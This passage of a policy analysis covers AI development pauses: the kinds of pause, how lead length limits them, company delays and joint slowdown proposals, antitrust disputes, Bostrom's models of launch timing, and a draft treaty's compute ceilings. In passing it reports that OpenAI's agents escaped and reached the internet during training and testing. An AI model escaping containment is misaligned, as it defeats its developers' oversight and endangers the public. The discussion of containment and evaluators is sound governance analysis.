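Foreign shareholders cannot expose or steal much unless they learn how the company uses its AI, and under the usual American restrictions they would learn almost nothing. Foreign ownership would then neither increase nor reduce misuse much. It would be better to let foreign shareholders appoint auditors who could inspect records of who had used the AI and for what, without handling the weights. But the host government would have to let foreigners check its own use of the AI, and it would be most likely to refuse when it had something to hide.

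## Pauses: what kinds there are and who can order them

A pause would give developers and officials more time, which they may need to deal with rogue AI or misuse. But "pause" can mean anything from a two-week break at one company to a worldwide ban lasting decades. An ownership scheme could make some of these pauses easier and others harder.

### Five kinds of pause

Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. What competitors do in the meantime also matters.

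| Kind of pause | Who orders it | What triggers it | What ends it | What rivals do meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company stops itself | Its managers or board | Their own judgement, for instance after a failed test | Their own decision | Carry on |
| Companies slow together | The companies, by agreement | A condition they have agreed | Another agreed condition, or one company breaking away | Companies outside the agreement carry on |
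| A host government stops its companies | A minister, an agency or the legislature | A legal standard or an official's judgement | The government lifts the order | Foreign companies carry on, and so do any domestic ones the order leaves out |
| States agree to slow | Several governments | A condition or date in the agreement | Another condition or date, or a state withdrawing | Companies in other countries carry on |
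| A halt with no end date | Governments, ideally all that could host such work | A judgement that nobody can yet build superintelligence safely | Strong evidence that somebody can | Nobody may carry on, but some may do so secretly |

A halt would also need an agreement between states. It is a separate kind of pause because nobody can say in advance when it will end, so the agreement would have to last through changes of government in every country that joined.

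Every pause in the table except the last allows some developers to keep working lawfully. The further behind those developers are, the longer the others can wait without being overtaken.

### The lead and the length of a pause

In an appendix on whether there should be one AGI company or several, Bostrom also warns that a leader with rivals close behind may lose the race if it pauses to add safeguards.

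Suppose the leader is *L* months ahead, meaning its nearest rival would need *L* months at normal speed to reach the leader's present position. If the leader slows to a fraction *f* of normal speed while the rival works at *r* times normal speed, the gap shrinks by *r* − *f* months every month, and the lead lasts *L*/(*r* − *f*) months.

| What happens | Six-month lead lasts | One-month lead lasts |
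|---|---|---|
| Leader works at half speed, rival at normal speed | 12 months | 2 months |
| Leader stops, rival works at normal speed | 6 months | 1 month |
| Leader works at half speed, rival at double speed | 4 months | About 3 weeks |
| Leader stops, rival works at double speed | 3 months | About 2 weeks |

A rival could plausibly double its speed of development. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). A rival that made a similar gain while the leader paused would catch up in about half the time.

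Suppose the leader's safety team needs ten weeks to finish its work and the rival continues at normal speed. With a six-month lead, the company can stop completely for those ten weeks and resume more than three months ahead. With a one-month lead, the rival overtakes it after about four weeks. The company could stay stopped for the remaining six, but a competitor that may have done no such safety work would then have the most advanced system. This would be harmless if the competitor were more careful than the leader, but the leader is unlikely to believe that it is.

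The company also has to guess how long its lead is, because rivals do not publish everything they have. OpenAI, for example, never meant to release the model behind most of the July break-ins. A cautious manager who thinks the lead is three months may therefore resume development after one.

Anthropic weakened a safety pledge for this reason in February 2026. It may now go ahead with a potentially dangerous model if a competitor has nearly caught up, as the Pakistani newspaper Dawn (2026) reported.

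### One company or several

How long a project can pause without being overtaken depends on its lead over the nearest rival still working, and that lead can be longer in OGI-1 than in OGI-N. Suppose AGI Corp is one month ahead of another American company and six months ahead of the best foreign project. In OGI-N, it can stop for one month before the American rival passes it. In OGI-1, the government might refuse that rival a licence or let AGI Corp buy it, and AGI Corp could then stop for six months with the same model and staff.

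OGI-1 gives the company room to pause but does not require it to. With no close rival, the company could instead use its six months to get further ahead, and the officials who had shut down its competitors might encourage it to do so.

A pause of more than six months would also require holding back the foreign project. Bostrom suggests that the United States could press other countries to ban competing projects, or use its influence over the supply of chips. He concedes that China might be more willing to close its own projects for a joint project between governments than for an American company, even if China could invest in the company on equal terms. Private ownership may therefore be a handicap for long pauses. Bostrom replies that if China would accept the joint project, it might also stand aside for an American company, particularly one so far ahead that competing was obviously futile.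 That is possible, but a country that feared American control of AGI would have little reason to treat the two offers alike.

Under OGI-N, the American companies could get the same six months by all slowing down together. None of them would then have to worry about the others, and only the foreign project would limit them. No company would have to close or merge, but they would have to trust one another.

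### Companies that stopped by themselves

Anthropic wrote in June that a pause by one company is "achievable immediately" but "accomplishes much less" than a joint one. A single-company pause would change which company leads without creating the wider deliberation that Anthropic thinks is missing.

OpenAI has since shown twice that a company can pause its work quickly. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, which Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* attributes to the escape of OpenAI's agents in July. The second pause began on 20 September, after an agent in training again reached the internet, and covered training and evaluation of the company's most capable models. It ended on 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

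OpenAI ordered both pauses and decided what to stop and when to resume. Both followed a breach, so they were more like closing a factory after an accident than the precaution Bostrom describes, in which a developer stops because its next system might be dangerous.

Anthropic came closer to that in November. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that the main purpose was to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, and that no security incident had prompted the delay. According to The Straits Times, staff who moved to security work found and fixed more than 18,000 issues in Anthropic's internal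 systems. Amodei said the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. The delay therefore had an end condition of sorts, but Anthropic alone would judge whether the progress was sufficient.

Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial because the leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". If Anthropic led by three months and its rivals kept their normal speed, the delay would use up nearly half of that lead.

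Anthropic also adopted a 14-day waiting period between finishing training a model that advances the frontier and using that model in research to improve future ones. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves.

If a company produces a new frontier model every four months, a two-week wait is short. Even if the wait added its full length to that cycle, 14 days would make it about 12% longer, while the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommended would make it 50% to 75% longer. The real effect would be smaller, since researchers can keep working with the previous model. But a fixed wait has more effect as development speeds up. If AI shortened the cycle to two weeks, a 14-day wait would double it.

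The Straits Times attributes the gap between 14 days and 60 days to pressure from investors and competitors. That is plausible, since Anthropic had just listed its shares. Still, the share price was up about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, though one morning's trading is weak evidence of how shareholders would react to a year's delay.

These episodes partly support Bostrom. Investor-owned companies stopped expensive work for weeks without a treaty or law requiring it. But their managers chose pauses short enough to keep the companies competitive. Nothing in their ownership obliged them to stop, and having shareholders worldwide would not oblige an OGI company to stop either.

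### Attempts to slow down together

Anthropic expects that it would slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. The main difficulty is verification. Anthropic points out that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and that a company could take the lead by secretly continuing while the others paused.

On 28 July, the first day it was open, 1,134 employees of companies building frontier models signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). They included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. The signatories wanted the US government to back international work on the technology and rules needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

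The statement did not ask any company to slow down at the time. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quoted Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories. He said they did not want a pause but wanted to be able to have one later, with a third party to support it.

The heads of the companies went further on 12 September. At 10 a.m. in New York, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for the industry to improve its models more slowly. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk of SpaceX replied within about an hour that "Dario is right", Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed at 12:30 p.m., and Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, endorsed the essay's direction that evening.

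Amodei explained that two things had changed his mind. AI had begun to speed up its own development considerably since about the summer, and the July incident had shown what a group of misaligned agents might do if they were more capable. He proposed three steps:

- Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access like that of an employee. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models.
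- Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the evaluators at once, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators could tell each company whether the others were keeping an agreement to slow down, but they would need to be independent, and they do not slow anything by themselves. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) quoted Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution, who warned that the auditing would remain voluntary and under company control until the companies settled and published their commitments.

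Amodei added that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Altman also expected progress to remain rapid, though slower than it could have been. So the plan is for companies to slow down together, with no date or capability level at which they would stop.

He also noted that the limit on a leading company applies to a whole country's industry. If American companies slowed by more than their lead over Chinese ones, he wrote, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead. In the example above, the American companies would share a limit of six months.

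### The antitrust waiver

Competition (antitrust) law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. Amodei therefore asked Washington for a narrow waiver that would let competitors discuss safety without breaking the law. The government would not have to take part. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the European Union cannot grant such a waiver because it abolished individual exemptions in 2004. Altman thought companies could start work on safety without waiting for an exemption.

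On 18 September, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI business, SpaceXAI, on behalf of paying customers across the country. They claimed that the statements of 12 September amounted to an illegal agreement that would give subscribers less for their money (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They did not object to companies deciding separately to slow down. If a court accepted this argument, American law would allow separate pauses, which achieve the least, but forbid companies to arrange more effective joint pauses among themselves.

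Other critics worried about who would be in charge. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian company Cohere, objected that a few powerful companies in one country would decide how fast AI should advance. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, and noted that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow. Even if the leader is sincere, a joint slowdown can preserve the advantage it would lose by pausing alone, because the followers have agreed not to catch up too quickly. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request for an exemption a ruse and proposed another way to structure safety talks between the companies.

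According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them slow down together. The administration called this "moat-digging", implying that the companies wanted to keep out competitors.

OGI-1 would require a much larger concession than Amodei's waiver, which would let the companies talk but leave them all in business. AGI Corp would need a waiver to buy its rivals, which would remove them permanently. A government that thinks talks favour the leading companies too much seems unlikely to approve a merger of all of them for safety, though it might approve one to beat China.

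The public evidence suggests that a longer joint slowdown had not begun by the end of November. It is hard to be sure, because companies can slow down without announcing it and the lawsuit gave them a reason to keep quiet. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reviewed his three steps and reported that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. He also welcomed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that recommends similar steps for the whole industry. He described Anthropic's measures as voluntary and unilateral, and asked for legislation on speed limits and pacing. He made that request without mentioning a joint slowdown, which would be strange if one were already under way.

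### What the host government would order

A host government could avoid the antitrust problem by ordering the slowdown itself. It also would not have to rely on the companies trusting each other, since it could send in inspectors and punish any that cheated.

The American government showed in June that it could act within hours, when its export controls led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Nolan reported that the government also made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide the model into restricted tiers, after officials decided that its capabilities were similar to those that had worried them in Anthropic's models. These orders restricted who could use finished models but did not stop either company from training the next one, so they were not pauses in development. A government could block every release for a year while the companies kept building more capable systems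 for their own use, which would do little to prevent an AI from escaping during training.

President Trump rejected the calls for a slowdown within two days. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarised his main reason as "whoever wins with AI wins". He also thought the warnings were exaggerated and blamed "negative forces" for them, according to NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had said a few days earlier that America could not pause because China would not. Bessent's argument applies Bostrom's point about leads to countries, but it doesn't show that America cannot pause. If America is ahead, it can slow down for a while whatever China does, though how long is an open question.

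Trump's other objection was about who should decide. He said the only guardrail AI needs is "a strong and smart president" (Chitwood, 2026, *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed Is 'A Strong and Smart*). Under that approach the host government could still order a pause, but the decision would depend on one person's judgement, and companies could not know in advance what would start or end a pause. Bostrom's model permits this because it doesn't require the government to write down the safety standards a company must meet before resuming.

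Congress could write the restrictions instead. In *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Garekar (2026) found Congress divided and thought major safety legislation unlikely before a serious incident. Lotz noted that by the end of November the balance of power in Washington was about to shift and calls for new restrictions were growing. Senator Bernie Sanders had already been pressing for a pause that would make the most advanced AI illegal, which is closer to a halt than anything the companies proposed.

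David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that the calls for a slowdown were "just another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt to have rules written in their own favour. The pauses and delays that followed partly meet his challenge. But he was asking each company to take the step that Anthropic had already said would accomplish much less, and a company that took it for long enough would lose its lead.

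### Agreements between states

Foreign companies limit what an American pause can achieve, and only other states can hold them back. In a June 2026 memo, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for an international organisation to oversee AI development. They wrote that one of its goals should be to let the world take coordinated action, "including slowing frontier development when needed", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. Such an organisation could call for a pause across borders, which no existing body can do with any force.

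In his September essay, Amodei ranked the agreements that governments might reach, starting with the easiest. As Huamani and Chan recount them, they are:

1. a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons;
2. testing of models before release, perhaps through a global standards body;
3. a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves;
4. a "full pacing, or even 'pause'", in which governments substantially limit the overall rate of development.

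The first two would reduce misuse without slowing development much. Amodei argued that a speed limit that slowed each country from extremely fast to somewhat fast progress would take away little of its strategic advantage. He compared it with Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side with enough to deter the other. The comparison works only if both sides slow by about the same amount and can check that they have.

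Amodei does not want to go beyond the last item. In November he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he said Anthropic would stop if it believed that nobody could build AI safely. So far the United States and China have taken a smaller step than any on his list. In September the White House announced steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which might help the two governments respond to an escaped AI but does not slow AI development in either country.

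Foreign governments would have slightly more power under OGI if AGI Corp adopted Bostrom's shared switch, because enough of them acting together could stop its data centres in the United States. But the switch would stop only AGI Corp. If a rival were a month behind, a pause longer than about a month would put that rival ahead, and the governments might have no switch for its data centres.

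## Whether a pause is worth having

If pausing would do more harm than good, an ownership scheme loses nothing by leaving out a rule on pauses. Critics of OGI mostly assume a pause would be valuable. Bostrom examined that assumption in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a working paper from February 2026, seven months after he proposed OGI. Bostrom (2026) asks when people alive today should want superintelligence to arrive, and finds that a long delay would often do them more harm than good.

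He objects to comparing building superintelligence to playing Russian roulette, because a person who refuses to play is safe, while about 170,000 people die every day in a world without superintelligence. He thinks humanity is more like a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The patient might die in surgery but will die fairly soon without it, and may do better to wait for a more skilful surgeon. The surgery comparison assumes that an aligned superintelligence would cure diseases and reverse ageing.

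### The simplest model

Suppose the average person has 40 years left to live. With an aligned superintelligence, medicine would reduce everyone's yearly risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching the superintelligence has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, the average person can expect to live (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years after a launch. This is more than 40 years if *x* is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

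Much smaller medical gains would still justify a large risk by this standard. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the threshold would be 33%, or 67% if life also became twice as good.

In replies to comments on the LessWrong version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom denied that his calculation made a 97% risk "acceptable". The calculation shows only when launching raises life expectancy, and he adds other considerations in later models.

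### Waiting for safer AI

The next model lets people wait while researchers make AI safer. Before the launch, everyone has a yearly death rate *m*₀ of 1/40, or 2.5%. After a successful launch, the rate falls to *m*₁, or 1/1,400. The risk of catastrophe falls by a fraction *g* each year, which corresponds to a continuous rate *r* = −ln(1 − *g*). Rearranging Bostrom's formula for the best launch date shows that people should launch once the risk has fallen to

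*p* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*).

If the risk falls by 10% a year, *r* is about 0.105 and it is worth waiting until the risk reaches *p*, about 19%. Starting from a 20% risk, that wait is eight months. If the risk falls by 50% a year, it is worth waiting until it reaches about 3%, because each year of waiting halves it. If it falls by only 1% a year, people should launch at a risk of 69%, since most of them would die before safety research made much difference.

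Bostrom then adds discounting, which gives less weight to years further in the future. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 years and one of 40 years is worth 18. This lowers the highest tolerable risk from 97% to 44% when the choice is between launching now and never launching. The figure rises to 72% if life after the launch is twice as good.

Extra years may also matter less to people who already expect a long life. Few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. Bostrom represents this by raising the discounted, quality-adjusted years to the power of 0.74, a typical value from health economics. This lowers the tolerable risk to about 61%.

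The same changes affect how long people should wait. Each column after "Basic model" adds one assumption to the column before it:

| Risk now | Yearly fall in risk | Basic model | 3% discounting | Life twice as good | Extra years matter less |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years | Launch now | 1.1 years |
| 20% | 50% | 2.6 years | 2.6 years | 1.9 years | 2.3 years |
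| 50% | 1% | Launch now | 29 years | Launch now | 4.4 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 80% | 10% | 13.8 years | 15.8 years | 11.1 years | 12.5 years |

Bostrom describes most of the delays as modest, typically under ten years. But eight years would be far longer than any pause an AI company has taken. Some results also depend heavily on the assumptions, as the row with a 50% risk and 1% yearly progress shows.

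The constant death rate also overstates how many people would die during a short delay. It gives the right average of 40 remaining years of life, but it implies that 2.5% of people die in the first year. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.8% of the world's population a year, because most people are still far from old age. With the real death rate, the best delay for a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year would be several years instead of eight months.

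### Reaching AGI quickly and pausing late

Safety research probably won't progress at a constant rate. Before AGI exists, researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess which findings will carry over. Once they have AGI, they can test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with their research. Bostrom expects rapid progress for a few months, then slower progress as researchers run out of easier problems.

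In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away and the risk of catastrophe falls by 10% a year until then. Once AGI is available, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for 3.6 months, 25% for the next year, 10% for five more years and 2% after that. If the risk starts at 20%, it is about 12% when AGI becomes available. The best choice is then to pause for 3.6 months, during which the risk falls to about 8%. Another year would reduce it by only two percentage points, while 2.5% of people in the model would die from other causes. If the risk starts at 50%, the best pause lasts 1.3 years and ends with the risk at 15%.

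This is why Bostrom favours reaching AGI quickly. He would then pause before launching it, an approach he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If people in the same scenario could have AGI immediately, with an initial risk of 20%, their best plan would be to develop it at once and pause for 1.3 years before launch. They would launch four years earlier than in the original plan, at a risk of about 10% instead of 8%.

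Bostrom also models the case where nobody knows the risk but people can test the system. A system with a 20% risk fails a test 20% of the time, so passing once is only weak evidence that it is safe. In the scenario above, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and reduces the average risk at launch from 15% to 11.5%. In another scenario, testing shortens the pause because good results allow an earlier launch. He concludes that a rule based on test results is better than a fixed date, provided the people in charge let the results change their decision.

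In the models, a catastrophe can happen only at launch, though Bostrom acknowledges in a footnote that there may be no single moment of launch. The models therefore leave out one danger of a late pause, which is that the company would already have a working AGI on its computers. The agents that escaped from OpenAI in July 2026 did so during testing. If the AGI could escape or someone could steal it, the company would need effective containment before starting the pause. Pausing before anyone had built such a system would avoid this problem.

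### How a pause could backfire

Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could make things worse. If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause when it matters. Work could move to less careful developers or secret programmes. An exemption for national security could shift work into the military, reducing public oversight and increasing the danger of a coup. A government might also build an enforcement system so powerful that it becomes oppressive.

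Another problem is that chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause. When it ended, developers could use all those improvements at once, and AI might improve more suddenly than if they had never stopped. Bostrom also worries that a temporary pause could become permanent, because the people in charge might prefer to wait a little longer each time the launch date arrived.

These dangers are plausible, but Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely they are. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that several of them are dangers of a failed pause, since a successful one would also stop work on chips and algorithms. That is fair under this definition of success, but people who campaign for a pause can't be sure of getting a successful one.

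Bostrom considers a pause by the leading developer relatively attractive because it needs no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up. He thinks a government moratorium is more likely to last too long, and that an international prohibition is the most likely to become permanent because development couldn't continue anywhere. But he sees some promise in an agreement between the United States and China to suspend large training runs for a fixed time, perhaps with inspectors checking that the biggest data centres are idle.

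The pauses in Bostrom's models are often longer than the leading developer's lead over its competitors, which he says is currently a small number of months. If AGI were available today with a 20% risk, the best pause in his main scenarios would last 1.3 years, much longer than a company with such a lead could manage alone. His preference for a voluntary pause by one company therefore conflicts with his estimate of how long a pause should be.

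### Future generations

The models in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* count only people alive today. Bostrom calls this a person-affecting perspective and leaves the interests of future generations for later work. In a reply to comments on the paper, he wrote that he wouldn't argue this view was correct, but that it might form part of a more plausible one.

One commenter found the perspective indefensible even as a starting point, because it implies that every past generation should have risked human extinction for a tiny chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that governments spend much more on their current citizens than on people in the distant future. The commenter answered that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether there are any, and that politicians would surely consider it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile, even if everyone alive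 remained happy.

Another commenter tested how much the results depend on this assumption. With a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, the best delay in the basic model is eight months, which gives people a life expectancy of 1,120 years. If they were willing to give up 10% of those years for future generations, they could wait 11 years, which would leave them a life expectancy of about 1,000 years and reduce the risk at launch from 19% to about 6%. A 10% sacrifice lengthened every delay in the basic model by at least four years. Bostrom's case for haste therefore depends on people giving future generations almost no weight.

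At the opposite extreme, someone might care only about humanity's survival. Suppose that dangers other than AI have a 0.1% chance of causing extinction each year, an invented figure, and that superintelligence would remove them. If this figure replaces the yearly death rate in the formula, and the rate after launch is set to zero, launching is best once its risk has fallen to about 1%. If the risk started at 20% and fell by 10% a year, that would take 29 years. If the yearly chance of extinction from other dangers were 1%, the wait would be about eight years. Bostrom mentions that a 2003 paper of his showed that even very long delays can be best from this perspective if they reduce the risk.

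Extinction is also irreversible, whereas later generations can end a delay that lasts too long. Bostrom answers that a pause might become permanent, or that civilisation might collapse before anyone builds superintelligence. A collapse could remove the opportunity, but a ban leaves people alive to repeal it. People who die during a pause permanently lose their chance to benefit from superintelligence, so the disagreement is largely about whether their deaths can outweigh the loss of everyone who might live later.

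### Consent

In the 2025 discussion of OGI, Bostrom told an opponent of AGI that the opponent and their family would probably live longer if someone developed it. A commenter replied that they would refuse even a bet with a 99% chance that humanity would flourish and a 1% chance that it would end, because they objected to gambling with other people's lives. Under the simplest model, the bet would raise life expectancy from 40 years to 1,386, but that doesn't answer the objection.

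In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström makes consent central to his criticism of Bostrom's paper. He considers it shockingly elitist that the paper doesn't mention consent. He accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban on superintelligence, so he asks for a solid majority of the world's population. He also doubts that most people share the preferences in the models, and guesses that the average person wouldn't accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe for the chance to live to 1,000.

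Bostrom answered a similar objection in the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. A doctor can analyse a heart patient's options even though the patient makes the final decision about surgery, and Bostrom thinks people can likewise study the timing of superintelligence without settling who should decide. He expects the decision to come from a process that is neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate. The comparison justifies doing the calculation, but it doesn't give a company or government the right to act on the result. OGI wouldn't provide consent either, because people without shares would face the same risk as shareholders, and most shareholders would have little say over a launch.

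Delay also raises a problem of consent, since a majority could vote to wait while a dying minority wanted to launch AGI. Commenters disagreed about whether the delay would harm that minority. One argued that someone who blocks a cancer cure harms the patients who die without it. Another replied that the disease harms them and the person who blocks the cure only withholds a benefit, which is easier to justify. On the second view, exposing people to a risk of extinction needs a much stronger justification than making them wait.

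Häggström also accuses Bostrom of a motte-and-bailey tactic, which means making a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. He argues that if critics called the paper reckless, Bostrom could say he was only exploring one moral perspective. The complaint has some basis, since Bostrom writes that his analysis doesn't on its own support any particular policy but then offers "swift to harbor, slow to berth" as a possible practical lesson. Häggström's most striking example is weaker. He points out that the models sometimes favour launching at a 95% risk, but this happens only in the basic model, where people don't discount the future, and only if safety research makes almost no progress. With 3% discounting and no progress, the best choice at that risk is never to launch.

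### The old, the sick and everyone else

Even people who care only about themselves would disagree about how long to wait. Suppose the risk is 50% and falls by 10% a year. Under the basic model, a person with ten years left to live would wait about four months, while one with 60 years left would wait nearly 13 years. The older person has little time to wait for much safer AI, and the younger one has more to lose from an early catastrophe.

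Bostrom accepts that old, sick and poor people should generally want superintelligence sooner. He argues that this can favour speed, since many ethical theories give extra weight to the worst off. Someone who thinks a life of about 70 years is complete would reach the opposite conclusion, because the young would then have much more at stake. Bostrom rejects this view, partly because people now associate old age with illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure.

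A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* thought the paper really took the position of a person over 60 with cancer and no family. Younger people might live long enough to benefit from medical advances that don't require superintelligence, and the paper never estimates how likely such advances are. But Bostrom does think it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years. In his reply to the commenter, he agreed that progress in longevity medicine would justify a longer delay, but noted that it has been slow so far.

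Another commenter doubted that everyone would get the treatments. If only one person in ten did, the average life expectancy after a successful launch would still be 176 years, and a risk of up to 77% would be acceptable under the simplest model. But nine people in ten would be risking their lives without getting the treatments. Bostrom's paper leaves out most questions about who would benefit. Those questions matter here because an ownership scheme partly determines who can afford the treatments, so OGI would need to spread its profits widely for the average to reflect what most people would gain.

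### What each position requires of a scheme

People who put the risk at around 1% would have little use for a rule on pauses. In nearly all of Bostrom's models, the best choice at that level is to launch immediately, unless safety research is progressing exceptionally fast. They could reasonably see OGI's lack of a pause provision as an advantage, because officials might misuse one or keep a pause going too long.

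OGI would need an explicit provision for the pause that Bostrom considers most useful, the one between an AGI's completion and its wide release. Somebody must be able to order that pause, and for long enough to make the system safer. OGI allows the host government to do this but doesn't require it. A provision could forbid wide release until the system had passed certain tests. To reduce the danger of a permanent ban, the pause could end after a fixed time unless the government published new evidence for extending it. Bostrom warns that it would be hard to write precise enough safety criteria. But without any criteria, a company or government that wanted to launch could decide for itself that the tests were good enough.

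People who think the risk is very high and falling slowly, or who give great weight to future generations, have reason to want a halt before development continues. The power to pause at a late stage would not satisfy them, because developers would already have built the dangerous system. They could still support OGI as a way to organise development after the halt.

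## Proposed treaties to halt superintelligence, and how they would be verified

Halting the development of superintelligence requires governments to agree on what to stop and to check that everyone has stopped. The most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in November 2025. Its 15 articles come with commentary and precedents, mostly from arms control. Scher and colleagues doubt that AI companies will learn to align superintelligence before they build it, so they want countries to stop well short of it, potentially for decades. They describe the agreement's numbers as best guesses that negotiators would revise.

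### Limits on training and chips

Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what AI systems can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They limit the computation used in training instead, measured in FLOP:

- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP.
- Nobody may use more than 10^23 FLOP to train a model further if it existed before the treaty.
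- Above 10^22 FLOP, a developer must report a permitted run in advance, show its code and data, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. It may use only techniques on an approved list.
- Up to 10^22 FLOP, anyone may train a model without approval.

The treaty also requires any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s to be in a declared, monitored facility. The H100 is a widely used Nvidia chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.

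To apply the training limits, multiply the number of chips by their speed and the length of the run. An H100 performs about 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP per second if it runs at half its top speed in 8-bit arithmetic. Three invented runs would then come out as follows:

| Developer | H100s | Length | Computation | If the model is new | If the model predates the treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University laboratory | 16 | 3 days | 4.1 × 10^21 | Free | Free |
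| Small company | 1,000 | 3 days | 2.6 × 10^23 | Needs approval | Banned |
| Large developer | 10,000 | 5 days | 4.3 × 10^24 | Banned | Banned |

The two ceilings differ because the small company would train a new model from scratch, while an older model may already have had far more training than the treaty now allows.

With 16 H100s, the laboratory could reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10^24. Someone with that many unmonitored chips could therefore break the approval rule fairly easily, but training a banned model would be slow.

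These ceilings are low by current standards. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. MacAskill's international project would require approval only above 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times the ceiling in the draft treaty.

### Restricted research and permitted uses

Limits on computation would not be enough for long, because better algorithms have been cutting the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of about three each year. On that trend, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take 10^22 just over four years from now, and anyone with 16 H100s could then train it in a week. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven.

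The treaty would therefore restrict research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to spread training across many small sites, and better AI chips. An international technical body would classify each topic as controlled or prohibited. Researchers could continue controlled work under monitoring, but members could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Scher and colleagues think restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they see no other way to stop progress.

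The proposed limits are already out of date because they reflect the algorithms of August 2025. If algorithms have kept improving at the same rate, a training run of 10^24 FLOP in December 2026 would produce a model about as capable as one that took 4 × 10^24 FLOP in August 2025, which is roughly what DeepSeek-R1 used. The limits include some margin for this improvement, but each year without a treaty reduces it.

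People could keep using existing AI models, and companies could keep selling access to them. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery and self-driving cars, could continue. The technical body could permit runs above the ceiling for purposes it considered safe.

Models with published weights, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, would also stay in use, so a halt would do little about the misuse of today's AI. The treaty would only stop people from improving these models with large amounts of further training.

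### The coalition and its enforcement powers

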